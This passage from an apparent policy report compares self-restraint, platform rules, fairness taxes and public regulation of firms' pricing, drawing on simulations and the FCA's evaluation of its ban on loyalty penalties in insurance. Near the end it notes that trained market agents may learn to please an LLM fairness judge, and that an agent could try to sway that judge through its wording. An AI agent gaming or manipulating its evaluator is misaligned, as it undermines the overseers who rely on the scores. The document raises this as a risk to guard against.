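Public law handles this case better because it can apply wherever the buyer is. The Digital Services Act covers any marketplace that serves people in the EU, wherever it is based, and a duty to hire a licensed regulator could apply to the seller on every site it uses. The state can make platforms inspect every listing without doing so itself. In the charger example, the marketplace gained 25 cents from each false sale, so an expected liability above 25 cents per sale would give it a reason to remove the seller. If every marketplace faced that liability, B would have no lax site to move to.

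The state should therefore set minimum rules and liability for all platforms, and platforms should do the daily checking and removal. Someone outside the platform should test its rankings, because that is where the platform's income is most at stake. A marketplace with no staff or assets in the buyer's country could still ignore the law, and the regulator would then have to work through companies it can reach, such as payment processors.

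## What regulation costs compared with voluntary restraint

Laws that cover every seller cost money to write, enforce and obey. Voluntary restraint avoids some of that expense, but a firm that restrains itself may lose sales to rivals that don't. Researchers have quantified these costs mainly for pricing, where a firm's software may charge groups differently or set a price that only some groups will pay.

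### Restraint without rivals

Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Incentives in Response to Unfair Dynamic Pricing*, calculated what restraint would cost four simulated firms. Each firm sold one product to two groups of customers at a single price, and one group was more sensitive to price than the other. The study's fairness score is

fairness = 1 − |P₁ − P₂|

where P₁ and P₂ are the shares of the two groups that buy. If 80 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other buy, the score is 0.5. A firm could get a perfect score by selling to nobody, so the score means little without the profit figure beside it.

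Unrestrained firms chose the price that earned the most. Self-restrained firms chose the price that maximized profit multiplied by fairness. In a third version, a learning program acted as the regulator. It taxed unfair firms, revising the taxes every period, and spent the money on subsidies for customers, with about two thirds going to the more price-sensitive group.

| | Profit, A | Profit, B | Profit, C | Profit, D | Average profit | Average fairness |
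|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 2.63 | 2.24 | 2.87 | 3.34 | 2.77 | 0.41 |
| Self-restraint | 2.27 | 1.65 | 2.51 | 3.17 | 2.40 | 0.76 |
| Tax and subsidy | 2.37 | 2.26 | 2.00 | 3.43 | 2.51 | 0.79 |

Self-restraint cost the firms 13 per cent of their profit on average, but the loss ranged from 5 per cent for firm D to 26 per cent for firm B. Firm A raised its fairness score from 0.08 to 0.85 and lost 14 per cent. Firm B lost almost twice as much but raised its score only from 0.24 to 0.59. A firm can't use the current unfairness of its prices to predict how much restraint will cost.

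The regulator achieved slightly more fairness than self-restraint at an average cost of 9 per cent of profit, probably because the subsidies helped customers to buy. But its advantage in profit over self-restraint is no larger than the standard error, and the losses were uneven. Firm C lost 30 per cent of its profit under the tax and ended up less fair (0.58) than when it restrained itself (0.66). A simpler regulator that set its taxes only once did worse than self-restraint on both measures, with an average profit of 2.25 and fairness of 0.72.

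These results are weak evidence about unilateral commitment in a competitive market, because the four firms had no rivals. A firm may well be able to afford restraint if its customers can't go elsewhere. If it has a rival, much depends on whether the fairer price is higher or lower. C became fairer by raising its price, which would send customers to a competitor if it had one, whereas a firm that became fairer by cutting its price might gain customers.

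### A tax on unfair prices

*Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets*, the same team's 2025 follow-up, lets firms compete. Two insurers or five lenders each set separate prices for high-, middle- and low-income customers, and each customer chooses one firm or opts out of buying. The paper measures fairness as 1 minus the largest difference between any two groups' opt-out rates. If 5 per cent of high-income people and 25 per cent of low-income people go without insurance, with the middle group in between, the score is 0.8.

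Lenders that are each fair can still produce an unfair market when applicants can collect several offers. Under this measure, a market of fair firms is also fair, because each customer buys from at most one firm and the shares add up. If the share buying from any one firm differs between groups by at most ε, then opt-out rates in a market with n firms differ by at most nε. A regulator can therefore tax each firm based on its own sales records. The guarantee weakens as the number of firms grows, since five lenders with gaps of 5 percentage points each could produce a market gap of 25 points.

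The tax rate depends on which of 20 brackets a firm's own fairness score falls into. Under the fixed rule, the rate is roughly the firm's shortfall from perfect fairness, so a firm that scores 0.82 pays 15 per cent of its profit. The learned regulator adjusts these rates by trial and error to maximise after-tax profit multiplied by market fairness, with a penalty for rates far from the fixed rule. Profits in the table are after tax and scaled so that a cartel's profit is 1.

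| Market | Regime | Profit | Fairness | Opted out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Free market | 0.697 | 0.821 | 13.7% |
| Insurance | Fixed tax | 0.642 | 0.895 | 12.0% |
| Insurance | Learned tax | 0.707 | 0.895 | 12.1% |
| Insurance | Full collusion | 1.000 | 0.851 | 33.5% |
| Credit | Free market | 0.630 | 0.660 | 17.3% |
| Credit | Fixed tax | 0.551 | 0.712 | 15.9% |
| Credit | Learned tax | 0.622 | 0.767 | 21.8% |
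| Credit | Full collusion | 1.000 | 0.709 | 39.5% |

Compared with the free market, the learned tax raised insurers' profit by about 1 per cent and lowered lenders' by about 1 per cent. Fairness rose by 9 per cent in insurance and 16 per cent in credit. According to the researchers, insurers gained because competition normally holds profits well below what firms could earn by coordinating, and a tax that pushes every firm in the same direction helps them coordinate without an agreement.

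The two markets probably differ because of their richest customers. High-income people in the simulation are the least sensitive to insurance prices, so insurers can narrow the gap partly by charging them more, without losing many. High-income borrowers are the most sensitive to the price of credit, because they have other ways to raise money. They also cost lenders far less to serve, about 0.5 each compared with 2.2 for low-income borrowers. Lenders that narrow the gap therefore lose some borrowers who cost little to serve and gain some who cost more.

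In both markets, the learned tax lowered opt-outs among low-income people and raised them in the other two groups. The credit market became fairer partly because fewer people overall received loans.

The fixed tax costs less than it appears to, because the study counts the tax paid as a loss, although a government could spend that money or give it back. In insurance, both taxes produced the same fairness and almost the same opt-outs, so much of the difference in profit between them is probably the tax itself.

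The study doesn't count buyers' savings either. It measures welfare as profit times fairness, which makes a cartel the best regime in both markets (0.85 in insurance and 0.71 in credit, compared with 0.63 and 0.48 for the learned tax). The cartel even scores higher on fairness than the free market, because its prices drive the groups away at more similar rates. The researchers acknowledge this flaw in the fairness score and suggest comparing buyers' surplus across the groups instead. So far, they have shown that a well-chosen tax can cost firms little, but choosing it took two million training steps in the insurance market, and a real regulator couldn't experiment on anything like that scale.

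### When a fairness rule softens competition

Neither study includes a firm that restrains itself while its rivals don't. Theory helps with that case, and it also shows how a fairness rule can unintentionally harm customers.

*Fairness Regulation of Prices in Competitive Markets* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) models the "loyalty penalty", the practice of charging loyal customers more than new ones. Two firms sell in two markets, and each has loyal customers in one of them. A rule limits how far each firm's prices can differ between the markets. If the firms compete fiercely, the rule can leave both firms and customers better off, because it limits cut-throat discounting and saves customers from constant switching. If competition is weak, the rule can lead to prices like a cartel's. In UNSW BusinessThink's *How banning loyalty penalties can help*, Fu explains that a firm that offers its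 rival's loyal customers a low price may break the rule, so both firms stop undercutting each other.

When two insurers compete, the effect of a rule against charging customers different prices depends greatly on whether it binds one insurer or both. Suppose each insurer has 100 existing customers, and everyone must buy from one of the two. Switching is a nuisance, and the saving needed to make up for it is spread evenly across customers from £0 to £90. The prices below leave out the cost of claims.

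| | No rule | Rule for A only | Rule for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's price for its own customers | £60 | £45 | £90 |
| A's price for B's customers | £30 | £45 | £90 |
| B's price for its own customers | £60 | £67.50 | £90 |
| B's price for A's customers | £30 | £22.50 | £90 |
| A's profit | £5,000 | £4,500 | £9,000 |
| B's profit | £5,000 | £5,625 | £9,000 |
| Average price paid | £50 | £50.63 | £90 |

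If only A treats customers equally, its profit falls by a tenth, B's profit rises by an eighth, and the average price barely changes. A's loyal customers save £15, while B's loyal customers pay £7.50 more because A no longer offers them such a large discount.

If both insurers must follow the rule, everyone pays more and profits rise by 80 per cent. At £90, an insurer that cut its price by £1 would gain about 1.1 of its rival's customers, worth £99, but lose £100 on its own customers, so neither cuts. Firms that won't restrain themselves might therefore welcome a law that restrains everyone, and a regulator shouldn't treat their support as a sign that the law helps buyers.

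This example is a bad case for customers. Without the rule, the nuisance of switching is equivalent to an average loss of only £5 per customer, far less than the £40 price rise. Yang and colleagues suggest combining the fairness rule with a price cap. With a £50 cap, everyone would pay the old average without needing to switch, but the regulator would have to know the insurers' costs to set it.

Personalized prices raise a similar problem. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Regulation* (George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, 2026), a monopolist can use personal data to get more money from each customer, whereas rivals may use the same data to compete harder for customers who might switch. Limits on personalized prices are therefore safer where there is only one seller. Lei, Gao and Yang argue in *The Dark Side of Algorithms* that regulators should tackle unfair pricing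 and monopoly together.

### Britain's ban on loyalty penalties

The UK has applied such a rule to real firms since January 2022, when the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) began requiring home and motor insurers to charge renewing customers no more than equivalent new ones. Fairness here means the same price for the same risk, however long the customer has stayed. The FCA's *General Insurance Pricing* warned in advance that new customers might face big price rises and that customers might stop comparing insurers.

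In *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) used records from 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers to assess the remedies' effects. They are economists at the FCA, so the regulator was evaluating its own remedies.

| Average price | 2019–2021 | 2022 to early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £177 | £222 |
| Home, existing customers | £272 | £272 |
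| Motor, new customers | £458 | £569 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437 | £460 |

The extra amount that existing home insurance customers paid compared with new ones fell by almost half, from £95 to £49. Existing motor insurance customers had paid £21 less than new ones, and this gap grew to £109. The FCA counts that as a success because existing motor customers are lower risks and ought to pay less. Prices for new customers rose by about a quarter in both markets, as the theory would predict, though inflation was high at the time.

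Chan and colleagues compared policies that had penalized loyalty heavily with policies that hadn't, to separate the rule's effect from inflation. They estimate that the rule lowered motor prices by £6.63 per policy, or a little over 1 per cent. That would save drivers about £1.6 billion over ten years (range £163 million to £3.0 billion). The FCA had forecast £2.5 billion. They found no clear effect on home insurance prices, and suggest this is partly because competition is weaker there. The ten largest insurers have about 80 per cent of the home market, compared with 65 per cent of the motor market.

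That would fit Yang and colleagues' theory, but the evaluation can't really test it. If softer competition raised prices equally across all policies, a comparison between more and less affected policies would not show the rise.

Compliance cost small firms the most relative to their size. Insurers with up to £500 million in annual premiums reported average one-off costs of £5.0 million, more than twice the forecast, and £0.8 million a year after that. Larger insurers reported one-off costs of £6.3 million and annual costs of £1.2 million. These figures cover the whole package of reforms, including easier cancellation and new reporting duties. Only 11 firms supplied them, and firms with high costs may have been more likely to respond.

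### One judge's idea of fairness

A regulator that taxes unfairness must first choose which standard of fairness to measure. Thibodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Cohen and others that no two of four common standards for fair pricing can hold at once. Two of the four are equal prices and equal purchase rates.

One alternative is to let a language model judge fairness case by case. *FairMarket-RL* (Jadhav, Sevak and colleagues, 2025) trained software agents to trade electricity in a simulated market with two sellers and one buyer. After each round, a language model read a summary of prices, sales, profits and unmet demand. It scored fairness to the buyer and fairness between the sellers, each from 0 to 1, and the training program added both scores to the agents' rewards.

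By the end of training, the judge's scores averaged 0.88 and 0.87, compared with 0.35 to 0.40 for agents trained without them. But the same model supplied both the training reward and the final scores, so high scores mainly show that the agents learned to behave in ways it scores highly. Other measures also improved. One seller earned about 35 per cent more than the other without the judge, but their profits converged when it was used.

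Another reported result doesn't fit the experiment's description. Jadhav and colleagues report that the buyer got all the electricity it needed in 92 per cent of rounds. If stock and demand varied independently over the stated ranges, the sellers together would have had enough electricity to meet demand in only about 56 per cent of rounds.

The judge's standard of fairness is also debatable. The seller that earned more without the judge also had about a fifth more stock on average, and many people would think it fair for that seller to earn more. Two firms in a cartel might also agree on equal profits and balanced market shares, so protecting the buyer depends on the other score. If every firm's agents trained with one judge, they would share its mistakes, like lenders that use the same vendor.

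The sellers in this market could submit only prices and quantities. An agent that writes product descriptions could try to influence the judge through its wording. Jadhav and colleagues leave tests of this to future work. A regulator using this method should at least check the trained agents with a different model and with measures chosen beforehand.

### The four options compared

No experiment has run all four kinds of enforcement in the same market, so the ratings below are judgements. They assume that a firm could profit from breaking the norm. The risk of error is hardest to rate for public regulation, because it depends so much on the norm. A false product claim is fairly easy to prove, but a high price may look reasonable. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), the economist Mallesh Pai says that regulators struggle to call prices wrong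 unless they can point to a threat or an agreement.

| | Unilateral commitment | Opt-in mediator | Platform rule | Public regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | One firm, because rivals instruct their own agents | Members only, because any firm can stay out | Every seller on the site, because access depends on obeying, but sellers can leave | Widest, because the duty can follow a firm to every site it uses |
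| Information needed | Little beyond what the firm has, because it holds its agents' prompts, messages and accounts | Moderate, because the mediator must know who has joined and what they sell, but needn't watch outsiders | Moderate, because the site records prices and sales but not costs or product quality | Most, because the regulator must obtain and combine records from many firms |
| Speed | Fast, because nobody else has to agree | Moderate, because firms must first agree on a plan and hand over control | Fast, because the platform runs the software that lists and ranks sellers | Slow, because laws, investigations and appeals take months or years |
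| Cost to firms | Unpredictable, because it depends on whether buyers reward restraint and how rivals respond | Usually low, because firms join only if they expect to gain | Moderate, because sellers must accept the terms or lose access to buyers | Mixed, because compliance is hardest on small firms but a rule for all can raise profits |
| Risk of error | Moderate, because no outsider checks the firm's work, but a mistake affects only its own customers | Moderate, because a member can supply false facts about its product | High, because automatic checks and false reports can remove honest sellers quickly | Low for provable lies and high for prices, because a badly designed rule affects the whole market |
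| Risk of capture | Highest, because the firm can rewrite or drop its own rule | High, because members choose the mediator and buyers have no vote | High, because the platform earns money from the sellers it polices | Moderate, because large firms can lobby, but courts and voters can push back |
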